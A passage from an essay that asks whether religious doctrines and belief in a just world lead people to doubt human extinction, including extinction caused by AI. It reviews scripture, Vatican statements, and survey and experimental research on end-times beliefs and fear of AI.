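CLT's *The Great Conversation* explains that Jews, Christians and Muslims traditionally expect God to raise the dead and judge them. The medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides included the resurrection and the coming of the messiah in his thirteen principles of Judaism. Jewish texts disagree about whether humans will survive on this earth until the resurrection. In tractate Zevachim of the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic discussion, foreign kings hear the thunder at Mount Sinai and fear another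 flood. The prophet Balaam tells them that God has sworn not to send one. When they ask about a flood of fire, he answers that God has sworn not to destroy all flesh. This answer reads God's promise to Noah broadly, as ruling out the destruction of all flesh by any means, though the Talmud attributes it to Balaam, whom the rabbis seldom admired.

In the Talmud's tractate Sanhedrin, Rav Katina teaches that the world will exist for six thousand years and then lie desolate for one thousand. The Jewish year that began in September 2026 is 5787, so a literal reader would expect the desolation to begin in a little over two centuries. Maimonides dismissed this as one scholar's opinion and argued that the world would last for ever.

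Ecclesiastes Rabbah, an early medieval commentary on Ecclesiastes, contains the teaching most relevant to precaution. In it, God leads Adam around the trees of Eden, shows him how beautiful they are, and warns him not to ruin the world, because nobody will come after him to repair it. God's warning is close to the assumption in the argument about AI that nothing outside humanity will step in.

### Karma and cyclical ages

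In Hindu and Buddhist teaching, many of karma's consequences come only in a later life, which need not be human or on this earth. People may be reborn as animals, or in one of several heavens and hells. An extinction that killed kind and cruel people together would therefore not necessarily violate karma, because their next lives could still differ according to what they had done.

Buddhist texts also say that karma does not explain everything that happens to people. In a discourse to a wanderer named Sivaka, the Buddha lists other causes of painful feelings, including illness, changes of weather and assault. A Buddhist who follows this teaching does not have to attribute every death to a past misdeed. Psychologists have studied what people expect of karma in ordinary life, which may be a simpler and more immediate justice than the doctrine describes.

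Hindu cosmology gives reasons both for and against expecting humans to survive. The Puranas, a large group of Hindu scriptures, describe a repeating cycle of four ages in which virtue declines. Humanity now lives in the worst, the Kali age, which lasts 432,000 years and by the traditional reckoning began in 3102 BCE, so about 427,000 years remain. In the Vishnu Purana, the god Vishnu appears as Kalki at the end of this age and destroys the wicked, and the survivors become the seeds of a new and virtuous humanity. Someone who takes this chronology literally has reason to think that humans won't die out soon.

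Hindu cosmology includes the end of everyone on Earth. One day of the creator god Brahma lasts a thousand cycles of four ages, or 4.32 billion years. When the day ends, fire and flood destroy the earth, and living things reappear when the next day begins. Many modern Hindus don't treat these numbers as history or forecast, but those who do believe that extinction is certain and that life will return each time.

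In the Cakkavatti-Sihanada Sutta, an early Buddhist discourse, human morality and lifespans decline together until people live for only ten years. For seven days they see one another as wild animals and kill each other with swords. A few survive by hiding in forests and caves. When they come out, they embrace and resolve to stop killing, and because people behave better, their descendants slowly recover without help from a god. In another discourse, seven suns appear one after another in the far future and burn up the earth. The Buddha uses this to teach that nothing that arises from causes lasts.

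Neither tradition promises that humans will always live on this earth. Both teach that beings are reborn elsewhere and worlds form again, which would make the loss of humanity matter less. Belief in heaven can have the same effect. A woman who is sure that she will see her children again after death may find extinction less terrible but no less likely. Her belief would be a reason to do less about the danger, but not to deny that it exists. Buddhism also gives people a reason to do more, because extinction would end human birth, which it teaches is precious because it is very rare and offers the best opportunity to escape suffering.

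### Three views of providence

Some people who believe that God governs the world think that God would prevent human extinction. A believer who is sure of this has no reason to take precautions against extinction, but may still want to prevent lesser disasters, as Wells does. Others believe that God would prevent those disasters too. Torres quotes Tim Walberg, a Republican congressman and former pastor, who told constituents that if climate change was a real problem, God would "take care of it". Few Americans go that far. In a 2016 survey that Torres cites, 15% believed that God controls the climate, and 11% saw no need to worry about climate change because the apocalypse was imminent.

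On another view, God permits great disasters but preserves some people. The flood story follows this pattern, with eight people on the ark, and so does Groves's account of the last days. This guarantee offers very little protection to any particular person. If God preserved a million people out of eight billion, one person in eight thousand would survive, so everyone alive today would have almost as much reason to prevent the disaster as an atheist does. The guarantee matters more to people who care mainly about the distant future, because a million survivors could rebuild. Many secular writers think the worst thing about extinction is that nobody would be born afterwards.

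The third view is that God leaves the outcome to human freedom. In Deuteronomy 30:19, Moses tells the Israelites that he has set life and death before them and urges them to choose life. On this view, prayer and faith don't replace precautions, and if humans don't take those precautions, there may be nobody else who will. *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk*, written for a Catholic publication, presents work against human-made extinction as cooperation with God. Its author hopes that Christian imagination can strengthen people's moral connection with their descendants and so make them more willing to make sacrifices for the future.

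Riedener argues that Christians should take precautions whichever view they hold, because they can't know what God will permit. A driver who trusts in God still stops at red lights and checks the brakes. Belief in providence might justify some serenity about the outcome, but it doesn't excuse carelessness. The comparison has a weakness, because believers know that God allows fatal road accidents but don't know whether he would allow extinction. Riedener anticipates this objection and replies that if all the misery in history is compatible with God's goodness, extinction might be too.

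He draws on Aquinas to give three reasons why it would be gravely wrong for humans to cause their own extinction. First, God has given the species a natural purpose that includes having children, and extinction would end every chance of fulfilling it. Second, people who died through a technology they couldn't control would have been guilty of pride, because they had in effect made a decision about life and death that belongs to God. Third, they would have destroyed the most valuable part of the physical creation, the only physical creatures God made in his image.

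Causing human extinction can be wrong even if nobody intends it. Aquinas holds that someone who kills by accident is partly guilty if he failed to take due care, and Riedener applies this to humanity as a whole. Riedener also considers the duty not to cause extinction a strict one, unlike the duty to be generous. Humanity can't fulfil it by doing good elsewhere, just as a man can't make up for dangerous driving by giving to the poor.

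It is still hard to say how much care is due. Riedener thinks that safety research and international agreements would sacrifice little of the good that new technologies promise. That is plausible for research, but a long halt to AI development could delay new medicines, and Aquinas's principles would then require people to weigh the benefit against the danger. The ethicist Dominic Roser, as Riedener reads him, thinks Christians may give up some control over the future. Riedener finds this halfway position unstable and asks whether Christians should then check their brakes half as often as atheists. But if a person thinks there is an even chance that God would prevent a disaster, the expected benefit of a precaution is half as large. That would be a reason to spend somewhat less on it, though still a great deal when billions of lives are at stake.

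Riedener considers only extinctions after which no other intelligence takes over. That also excludes the cases that worry many people about AI, in which machines kill everyone and carry on by themselves. The charge of pride would apply equally to those cases. Whether the universe would have lost its most valuable inhabitants depends on whether a machine could also bear the image of God, which many Christians treat as the basis of human uniqueness.

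### What religious leaders have said about AI

Long before AI became a concern, churches considered whether humans might destroy themselves. In a 1983 letter on nuclear weapons, the Catholic bishops of the United States wrote that theirs was the first generation since Genesis with the power virtually to destroy God's creation. *Christianity & Existential Risk*, a Christian blog post, suggests that if Christians were right to work against nuclear destruction, they may also have reason to work against dangerous AI, unless the two differ in some relevant way.

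The Catholic Church has since addressed AI explicitly. One paragraph of the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a long document on artificial and human intelligence, concerns some researchers' fear that AI could threaten "the survival of entire regions or even of humanity itself". *Antiqua et nova* says that this danger demands serious attention, and immediately adds that misuse by malicious people is the more pressing concern. It discusses the danger under the heading of warfare, as a small step beyond weapons that choose their own targets. Most of the surrounding pages deal with other harms, such as disinformation, surveillance and AI's energy use.

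*Antiqua et Nova* ranks humans well above machines. It calls AI a "pale reflection of humanity" and says AI cannot have many of the capabilities specific to human life, but it evidently doesn't treat AI as harmless for that reason. It also quotes John Paul II, who said that humanity could turn the world into a garden or reduce it to a pile of rubble. This fits the view that God leaves the outcome to human freedom.

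Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, is about AI and calls for strong regulation and slower development. According to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, the most original Christian contribution to the debate is the conviction that human beings always transcend their achievements, their data and any technical simulation of them. The Church is thus strongly affirming human specialness while also asking for caution about AI.

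On 28 September 2026, a journalist on the papal plane asked Pope Leo XIV whether he worried that AI could pose catastrophic risks or even wipe out humanity. He said he wasn't in panic mode and slept at night (Mares, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV says he's not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears*). But he said the experts' concerns deserved to be taken seriously and were not "fake news". The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026) describes this as an apparent rebuke of President Donald Trump, who had called fears of AI going rogue a hoax. Leo added that a Vatican commission was looking for ways to keep AI from "destroying humanity or removing humanity from the conversation", according to Boston 25 News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*.

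In the Boston 25 News account, the pope bases his relative optimism on human effort. He thinks enough people are seriously interested in finding solutions, and he says it would be irresponsible to close one's eyes and insist that nothing will happen. He may also trust in God's protection, but he didn't give that as a reason to worry less, so his good sleep doesn't clearly support the worldview explanation. His remarks and the earlier Vatican document show that a person can hold orthodox Catholic beliefs and treat extinction from AI as a real possibility, but they don't show how many ordinary Catholics do.

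Extinction is less prominent in the statements that religious leaders have signed with others. In October 2025, Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The statement's preamble lists possible human extinction last, after risks that include lost jobs, lost freedoms and threats to national security.

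The Vatican launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM and others in 2020. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed it in January 2023, and representatives of Eastern religions, including Buddhists and Hindus, signed it in Hiroshima in July 2024. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Religious leaders could endorse these principles whether they think AI might kill everyone or find the idea absurd.

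## Surveys of religion, expected extinction and fear of AI

Ordinary believers don't always agree with their scriptures or leaders, so researchers have to ask them what they think. If the worldview explanation is right, religious people should be less likely than others to expect human extinction, including extinction from AI. There is some survey evidence about extinction in general, but hardly any about extinction from AI. Several surveys have found that religious people fear AI more than others do. This may not contradict the explanation, because people can fear AI without thinking that it will kill everyone.

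### Who expects humans to become extinct

The most direct evidence comes from an old web survey, which Tonn (2009) describes in *Beliefs about human extinction*. Almost 600 people answered questions about the future, and 45% of them believed that humans will become extinct. Many of those who believed this thought it could happen within 500 to 1,000 years, and others put it at least 5,000 years away. People who called themselves secular were more likely to expect extinction than people who called themselves Protestant.

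The difference fits the worldview explanation, but it concerns a remote event. A secular respondent may have reasoned that nearly every species eventually dies out. A Protestant who said no may have meant that Christ would return first, or that people will live forever in heaven. Neither answer shows what the person would think about machines killing everyone this century.

Tonn used logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of an answer while holding the others constant. Older people were more likely to expect extinction. So were people who often thought about the future and found it easy to imagine how it might go, which suggests that some of those who said no had hardly considered the question. People who felt that humans have little control over their future were also more likely to expect extinction, so feeling powerless doesn't seem to be reassuring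 by itself. Believers in providence may also feel that humans have little control, but they trust that God is in control.

A web survey about the future probably attracts people who enjoy thinking about it. Since such people were more likely to expect extinction, the 45% may be too high for the general population. The comparison between secular people and Protestants could still be sound, unless Protestants who volunteer for such surveys differ from other Protestants.

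Two other early studies, reported in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), gave similar totals. A slight majority of participants did not expect humanity to go extinct, and most of those who did thought extinction was at least 500 years away. People seem more concerned when researchers ask them for a probability. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked 185 Americans in July 2022 how likely extinction was in the next 100 years. The median answer was 5%, and almost three quarters said 1% or more. The two results are compatible, because someone can think extinction will most likely come in a thousand years and still see a small chance of it this century.

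Coleman and colleagues asked 143 people in China nearly the same question. Far fewer people belong to a religion there than in the United States. The median answer was 15%, higher than the American median, as one would expect if religion lowers such estimates. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the two countries differ in many ways besides religion.

The researchers also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the American sample and 40% in the Chinese one, and the difference was again not significant. So the Chinese participants were no more likely than the Americans to prioritize preventing extinction when its probability was modest. The samples were small and recruited online, but the results give a reason to doubt that religion is the main cause of people accepting the risk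 without making it a priority.

### What Americans mean by the end times

When Pew Research Center surveyed 10,156 US adults in April 2022, 39% said that "we are living in the end times". The share was 76% among Protestants in historically Black churches, 63% among evangelical Protestants, 27% among Catholics and 23% among people with no religion.

This belief is usually vaguer than it sounds. Only 10% of adults thought that Jesus would definitely or probably return in their lifetime, so at least 29% believed they were living in the end times without expecting to see his return. Some of them may have meant little more than that things were going badly. The coronavirus pandemic was then in its third year, and Pew notes that people have often thought the end was near during catastrophes.

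According to Aaron Earls of Lifeway Research, a Christian research organisation, Pew split the 39% into 14% of Americans who also believed that the world would get worse until Jesus returned and 25% who held some other view. The smaller group has a reason to take bad news about AI seriously, because its members expect conditions to get worse. But most of these Christians hold doctrines of the last days in which Christ returns while people are still alive, so they can expect a catastrophe soon and still believe that humans will never go extinct.

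### Five beliefs about the end of the world

Psychologists had mostly asked people only whether the end of the world was near. Matthew Billet suspected that it also matters who people think will cause the end and what they think will follow. *End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a questionnaire that measures these beliefs, developed through six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan, then gave the questionnaire to 1,409 US adults, including Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

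The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read about one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of its harm they could tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme action against it. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), the options included spending 10% of the country's economic output on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

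The questionnaire measures five beliefs separately. The table gives the main results as described in UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* and Petrova's (2026) *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*.

| Belief | What it concerns | What went with a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived closeness | How soon the end will come | Seeing the risk as more severe; more support for extreme action |
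| Anthropogenic causality | Whether humans will cause the end | Seeing the risk as more severe |
| Theogenic causality | Whether God or another supernatural force will cause it | Less support for extreme action |
| Personal control | How much influence one has over it | More willingness to accept drastic intervention |
| Emotional valence | Whether the end will be good or bad | Higher tolerance of risk; more support for extreme action |

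The result for theogenic causality best fits the worldview explanation. Billet suggests that people who believe the end is in God's hands are less motivated to support policies against human-made risks. This makes sense if they think God has already fixed the time and manner of the end, because no policy could then change it. Some may also think they shouldn't try to delay what God intends. By contrast, people who believe humans will cause the end can naturally see a dangerous technology as a serious threat, because it could be the means.

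A person can hold both beliefs. In every religious group, most people agreed that humans play a part in the fate of their species. Someone might believe, for example, that God will end the world by allowing a war that humans start. That person would score high on both scales, and could see AI as a severe danger while thinking that nobody can prevent it.

Believing that God will cause the end (theogenic causality) is also different from believing that God would save humanity from some other end. People often hold both beliefs, as Dan Wells does in his article for CARE. But another Christian could believe that God will use AI to end the world, and measuring theogenic causality wouldn't distinguish her from Wells.

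Opposition to extreme action also doesn't show that someone thinks the danger is small. Many people who fear AI would still refuse to live under martial law. Evangelicals, many of whom are conservative, may especially dislike giving the government more power, although the researchers did take political conservatism into account. Support for safety tests or an international treaty would be a better measure of ordinary resistance to the idea of extinction.

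People who thought the end was near wanted more done about global risks, and so, more surprisingly, did people who thought the end would be good. Both results go against the common assumption that apocalyptic believers don't care about a future they expect to be short. Billet and his colleagues found that neither religious fundamentalism nor a general tendency to believe in conspiracies accounted for the second result. In an interview for DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet said that people who expect a utopia and believe they have a part in the events before it can tolerate threats that distress others. This might explain why they tolerate more risk, but not why they'd support drastic measures to prevent it.

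#### How large the effects were

StudyFinds reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. The first figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39, the square root of 0.15. Assuming roughly bell-shaped scores, someone who knew two participants' end-of-world beliefs could correctly guess which of them saw a risk as more severe about 63 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. That is a fairly strong result for a survey of attitudes. But it combines all five beliefs, and beliefs about how close the end is and whether humans will cause it may account for most of it. Belief in a divine cause could contribute much less.

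About 280 people, a fifth of the sample, would have answered questions about technological risk. That category included disinformation as well as AI, so even they weren't judging extinction from AI alone. UC Irvine and UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes the results for all five kinds of risk together. The pattern could be weaker or stronger for AI, which scripture doesn't mention, than for war and natural disaster, which it often mentions.

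"The end of the world" was ambiguous too. Billet told DW that some people take it to mean human extinction, some the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and some the destruction of the planet. Nearly a third of the participants believed that the world would end in their lifetime, but not all of them necessarily expected everyone to die.

The religious groups differed on several beliefs. Evangelicals and Muslims were the most likely to expect a divine cause, and they saw the end more positively than others did. Nonreligious people scored lowest on belief in a divine cause and on belief that the end is near. These differences make it hard to predict a religious group's overall response, because the beliefs can have opposite associations with support for action. An evangelical's belief that God controls the end would go with less support, but her belief that the end is near would go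 with more. If the two cancelled out, a simple comparison of evangelicals and atheists would show no difference in support, even though both beliefs mattered.

Research on climate change has met the same difficulty. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a cross-national study of climate attitudes, describes the evidence on beliefs about the last days as mixed. In one study it cites, young evangelicals tended to see the apocalypse as a chance for renewal rather than outright destruction.

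### Why believers may fear AI more

*God or the Machine?* (2026) found in two surveys that more religious people had more negative attitudes toward AI. The first measured anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, and the second asked 411 religious Americans how much of a threat they considered AI. One might expect the opposite result if religious people trusted God to keep humanity safe.

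The link could still be weak. In a sample of 1,021, a correlation of only about 0.06 is statistically significant, and in a sample of 411 the threshold is about 0.10. The American survey compared more devout people with less devout ones and included no unbelievers, so it can't show whether a typical churchgoer is more afraid of AI than a typical atheist.

In the American survey, *God or the Machine?* examined three possible mediators, or ways religiosity might influence attitudes toward AI: moral progressivism, the belief that God created humans in his image, and an aversion to playing God. If the aversion to playing God explains the link, for example, devout and less devout people with the same level of aversion should differ less in their views of AI. The paper concludes that social identity and moral attitudes toward interfering with nature may shape the link. Those attitudes are close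 to the aversion to playing God, and neither concerns how likely AI is to kill people. The direction of influence is also uncertain, since people who already dislike AI may call it playing God for that reason.

Other surveys also found that many Christians are worried about AI, but often about its effect on their own religion. In September 2025, 61% of US Protestant churchgoers were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, including 67% of evangelicals and 55% of other churchgoers, according to Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI's impact on Christianity*. The question closest to extinction was in a poll that Business Insider reported in 2023, in which 32% of evangelicals strongly agreed that AI can be dangerous for society, compared with 24% of other Christians. Respondents could have been thinking of much smaller dangers than extinction, such as cheating in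 exams.

Christians who worry about AI may also use and trust it. Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat* draws on a survey of 1,514 US adults in November 2025. Christianity Daily's *Barna Survey Finds Nearly Half of Practicing Christians Trust AI* reports that 48% of practising Christians trusted AI to help them grow spiritually, and that they generally trusted it more than non-practising Christians did. Yet 83% worried that it could misinterpret scripture and 72% that it might replace clergy. *In God We Trust, in AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) also suggests that openness and resistance to AI can coexist among religious people, and points to the popularity of religious chatbots.

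Some research links religion to a calmer or more trusting attitude to AI. Fel and Kozak (2025) found that Christians had moderate and slightly positive feelings about AI, while unbelievers had the most varied and intense ones. Duke University's *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI* describes eight experiments by Keisha Cutright and Mustafa Karataş. When people actively thought about God, they became more willing to accept an AI's recommendations, including for films, dental treatments and romantic partners. These experiments are better evidence of cause than the surveys are, but accepting an AI's advice about a film doesn't show that someone would trust AI with humanity's survival.

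These findings are easier to reconcile if fear of AI and expectation of extinction are different things. A Baptist grandmother might think AI will probably mislead her grandchildren, replace her pastor and help a tyrant take power, but put the chance of extinction at zero because she is certain that Christ will return before humanity dies out. An atheist programmer might enjoy using AI at work but think there is a 10% chance that it will kill everyone. The grandmother would score much higher than the programmer on a questionnaire about anxiety, even though he thinks extinction is more likely.

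Prophecy can strengthen both fear of AI and the expectation that Christ will win. Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina quoted in Mint's *AI has a god problem*, said that his congregation was more anxious about AI than about anything else in his roughly 50 years of preaching, and that the more people hear predictions of doom, the more they conclude that "the preacher must have been right". His listeners may hold both attitudes, like the fringe Christians who see AI as a form of the Antichrist, but this is one pastor's impression of about 150 people.

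### The missing poll, and what could distort it

Pollsters have often asked Americans whether AI could destroy humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covers one such poll, from Politico. But no pollster seems to have published a breakdown of the answers by religion for any poll from 2025 or 2026. Those who already record religion may only need to publish one more table to fill this gap. A poll of about 2,000 people that included 500 evangelicals and 500 people with no religion could detect a difference of roughly six percentage points between the two groups, though weighting would make the smallest detectable difference somewhat larger.

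Such a table still wouldn't show that religion was the cause. Age alone could produce a difference. Take YouGov's 2023 figures for concern, 60% among adults under 30 and 30% among those aged 65 or over, and imagine a population with only these two age groups, in which religion has no influence on concern. If 30% of believers and 60% of unbelievers are young, then

believers: 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 30% = 39%

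unbelievers: 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 30% = 48%.

Unbelievers would appear nine points more concerned purely because more of them are young. Researchers can correct for this by comparing people of the same age, but the direction of the age difference can depend on the question asked. Tonn's older respondents were more likely to expect extinction. In the study by Billet and colleagues, end-of-world beliefs generally declined with age, except among evangelicals and Muslims.

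The effects of education and income could also be mistaken for effects of religion. In Pew's survey, people without a college degree and people with lower incomes were more likely to say that these are the end times. They may also have read less about AI, or have more immediate worries, such as losing a job. If they turned out to be less concerned about extinction, the cause could be these circumstances rather than their religion.

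Politics is harder to control for. Pew Research Center found that Republicans and people who lean Republican were more likely than Democrats to believe they were living in the end times. Liberals are also now more worried about AI than conservatives are. Comparing only people with the same politics would correct for this, but it could hide a real influence of religion if religion partly shapes their politics. For example, a woman's church might lead her both to distrust warnings about the environment and technology and to vote Republican.

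Data on Black Protestants could help separate the effect of religion from that of politics, because most of them vote Democratic, yet they are even more likely than evangelicals as a whole to believe in the end times. If both Black Protestants and white evangelicals doubted extinction from AI more than other people in their own party did, politics would be a much less likely explanation. Religion would be a less likely explanation if only white evangelicals showed this greater doubt.

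Billet's team measured several of these alternatives. End-of-world beliefs still predicted people's responses after the researchers accounted for conservatism and neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxious and upset. Conservatism explained less than 6% of the variation in end-of-world beliefs, StudyFinds reports, so these beliefs are not simply a sign of how someone votes. But the researchers could account only for what they had measured. A general distrust of institutions, for example, might lead people both to expect a divine ending and to oppose government action. The study also included no Hindus or Buddhists as groups, so it did not test belief in karma.

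### Whether AI weakens religion

All of this assumes that religion influences views of AI, but the influence could also run the other way. In *Exposure to Automation Explains Religious Declines*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues argue that robots and AI make people less religious. People pray partly for help with practical problems, such as an illness or a financial crisis, and may feel less need of God if machines seem able to solve them. The researchers think AI weakens religion more than earlier technology did because people attribute almost supernatural abilities to it. After a day-long seminar on AI, for instance, 76 business executives were more inclined to believe that automation lets humans "break" the laws of nature.

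To test the idea, they first compared 68 countries between 2006 and 2019, using surveys in which about two million people said whether religion was important in their daily lives. The importance of religion fell by about 3% per decade in countries with many industrial robots and hardly changed in countries with few. The difference remained after they accounted for national wealth, population, mobile phones and access to electricity. They also found a link between the spread of robots and religious decline across 110 metropolitan areas of the United States.

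Most people in a country with many industrial robots never work beside one, so evidence about individuals is more convincing than national robot counts. The team followed 69,021 New Zealanders over 11 years and linked exposure to AI at work with losing belief in God. Following the same people helps rule out the possibility that unbelievers had chosen jobs that involve AI. In another experiment, people who learned about automation became temporarily less sure of their religion than people who learned about equally impressive advances in science.

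If Jackson and colleagues are right, unbelief and worry about extinction could be correlated even if religion reassures no one, because exposure to AI could cause both. For example, a nurse whose hospital introduces AI might see how capable it is and become both less religious and more worried about where it is leading. This explanation fits Tonn's result less well, because few people had knowingly used AI in 2009.

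## Experiments on belief in a just world

Since the 1960s, psychologists have run experiments on the just-world belief, the idea that people get what they deserve. The belief doesn't require religion, so it might explain why some people with no religion also feel sure that humanity will survive.

### Lerner's theory and the suffering student

Melvin Lerner, the American psychologist who began this research, thought people could hardly live without the belief in a just world. Someone who studies for an exam or saves for old age gives up something now and counts on a reward later. That effort would be pointless if rewards and misfortunes fell at random, and Lerner and Simmons (1966), in *Observer's Reaction to the "Innocent Victim"*, argue that people who believed they did would be almost unable to act. They also argue that the belief has to apply to everyone, presumably because a world in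 which a stranger can suffer without deserving it isn't safe for anyone else. A person who sees an innocent stranger suffer therefore has a motive to think the stranger deserved it.

Lerner and Simmons tested this on 72 female psychology students. In small groups, the students watched on a monitor as another young woman tried to learn pairs of nonsense syllables and apparently received painful electric shocks for her mistakes. She was acting, and the shocks were fake. The experimenters chose a task at which anyone would make mistakes, so that the students couldn't easily blame her for the shocks.

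After ten minutes, the experimenters told some groups that she would go through a second session, and others that the experiment was over. Some groups voted on what should happen to her next, and learned that she would receive money instead of shocks. In another condition, the students had heard her object to the shocks and then give in because the students would otherwise not get their course credit. All the students then rated how likeable, mature and generally attractive she was.

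Participants thought less of the victim when they expected her suffering to continue and could do nothing about it. They were harshest when she was suffering for their sake. Lerner and Simmons had predicted this, reasoning that a generous person's suffering is especially unjust. However, Rubin and Peplau (1975), in *Who Believes in a Just World?*, mention several students who did not disparage the victim and complained instead that the experiment was cruel.

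Other psychologists repeated the result in the late 1960s and early 1970s, but later experiments often failed to find it. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (Dawtry, Callan and colleagues, 2020) combined 55 experiments from 1966 to 2016, with 5,947 participants. On average, people rated a victim less favourably when the injustice was greater, but only by 0.15 standard deviations. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, then about 54 times in 100 a person who saw the greater injustice would think worse of the victim than a person who saw the lesser one. In the four experiments with Lerner as first author, the difference was between 0.87 and 1.69 standard deviations.

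Even 0.15 may be too high, because published studies had found larger effects than unpublished ones. Dawtry and colleagues recalculated the average under several assumptions about which results were missing from their data. Most of the new averages were between 0.04 and 0.13. The most pessimistic assumption gave −0.21, which would mean that people think better of victims who suffer more injustice, but the researchers considered this assumption unlikely because so many of the results they had collected were not significant.

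The effect was larger when the material was more upsetting. The students in Lerner's experiment believed they were watching real pain as it happened, whereas many later participants read a few sentences about a stranger. The older studies were also more upsetting, so the decline in the effect could reflect a change in manners since the 1960s. To separate the two explanations, Dawtry and colleagues ran two experiments in which people learned about the same crime in different ways, for example by watching footage of a robbery or reading a description of it. The more upsetting version led people to think worse of the victim.

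### Measuring the belief

Rubin and Peplau wrote a questionnaire, the Just World Scale, to find out who believes most strongly in a just world. People rate how much they agree with statements such as "By and large, people deserve what they get". Agreeing with certain other statements, such as that good deeds often go unrewarded, lowers the score. People with high scores tended to be more religious, to admire political leaders and existing institutions, and to have negative attitudes toward underprivileged groups.

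The link between just-world belief and religion makes the survey evidence harder to interpret. If religious people turned out to be more doubtful about extinction from AI, the reason might be a general sense that life is fair, which many of them share with unbelievers, rather than any doctrine about God. The questionnaire also measures things other than a sense of justice. One item is the statement that men who keep in shape have little chance of a heart attack, and a person could agree with it because of something a doctor had told him.

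Psychologists have since divided the belief in several ways. *Racial ideology, system justification, and just world belief in African Americans* distinguishes general just-world belief, about how life treats other people, from personal just-world belief, about how it treats oneself. A woman might think that life has treated her fairly but most other people unfairly. *Maternal belief in a just world and moral commentary* separates immanent justice, in which misfortune results from past wrongdoing, from ultimate justice, in which a later good makes up for an undeserved loss. Extinction would be especially hard to reconcile with ultimate justice because, unless there is an afterlife, nobody would be left to receive the later good.

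People also differ in where they think justice comes from. Stroebe, Postmes and colleagues (2015), in *Belief in a Just What?*, developed a scale with five possible sources: God, nature, other people, oneself and chance. Two people equally confident that life is fair could react differently to a report that an AI company had ignored its own safety rules. The report would give someone who relies on other people for justice a reason to worry, but someone who relies on God could stay calm.

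### From injustice to denial

People can keep believing that the world is just by thinking badly of a victim, but they can also help the victim, which makes the world a little fairer. According to *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?*, people may rationalise the suffering instead if helping is impossible or would demand too much of them. They can also deny that anyone is suffering. Rubin and Peplau write that many Germans under the Nazis either denied the mass murders or decided that the victims must have deserved them. They also quote a description of how Americans reacted to atrocities in Vietnam: "it never happened and besides they deserved it".

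The students Lerner tested could hardly deny suffering they had just watched. A future disaster is easier to deny because nobody has seen it. If blaming its victims would seem absurd, someone who believes in a just world may instead doubt the evidence that the disaster will happen.

Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, proposed that warnings about climate change might make people who believe in a just world more sceptical of it. These warnings often feature children, who will suffer from global warming although they did not cause it.

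The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes a first experiment in which 97 Berkeley students answered questions about their politics, their scepticism about global warming and their belief in a just world. They then read a news article that began with facts from the United Nations' climate panel. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and half read one that ended with possible solutions, such as technology to reduce carbon emissions. The dire ending made students more sceptical, particularly those who believed strongly in a just world. Strong believers in a just world who read about solutions became less sceptical.

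Feinberg and Willer had assigned the articles at random, so the different endings probably caused the different reactions. But they had only measured the students' belief in a just world, not changed it. Students with strong and weak beliefs may have differed in other ways, such as in how much they trusted existing institutions, and a reader who trusts institutions might take an apocalyptic ending for exaggeration. The dire article also differed from the other one in two ways, since it was more frightening and offered less hope of a remedy.

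In the second experiment, Feinberg and Willer tried to change people's belief in a just world. As Kaplan describes in *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, they asked 45 people online to unscramble sentences. Half of them got sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the others got sentences saying that it often doesn't. This kind of task, known as priming, is meant to make an idea more active in people's minds without their noticing. The participants then rated the evidence for global warming from one (very solid) to six (not at all solid) and answered similar questions.

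Next the participants watched two short films by the Environmental Defense Fund, a charity. In one, a train speeds toward a small girl. In the other, anxious children imitate a ticking clock and describe what climate change will do. When the participants answered the questions again, scepticism was 29% higher among those who had unscrambled the sentences affirming justice. On the six-point scale, that could mean, for example, an average of 3.1 instead of 2.4. These participants were also 21% less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

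The second experiment is better evidence that the belief itself made a difference, but its groups had only 22 and 23 people. In a simple comparison between groups of that size, a difference must be at least about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true difference were 0.2, the experiment would find a significant result only about one time in ten, and that result would overestimate the difference at least threefold. Everyone also watched the frightening films, so the experiment couldn't show whether people primed with justice would have reacted differently to a film about solutions.

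### What larger studies found

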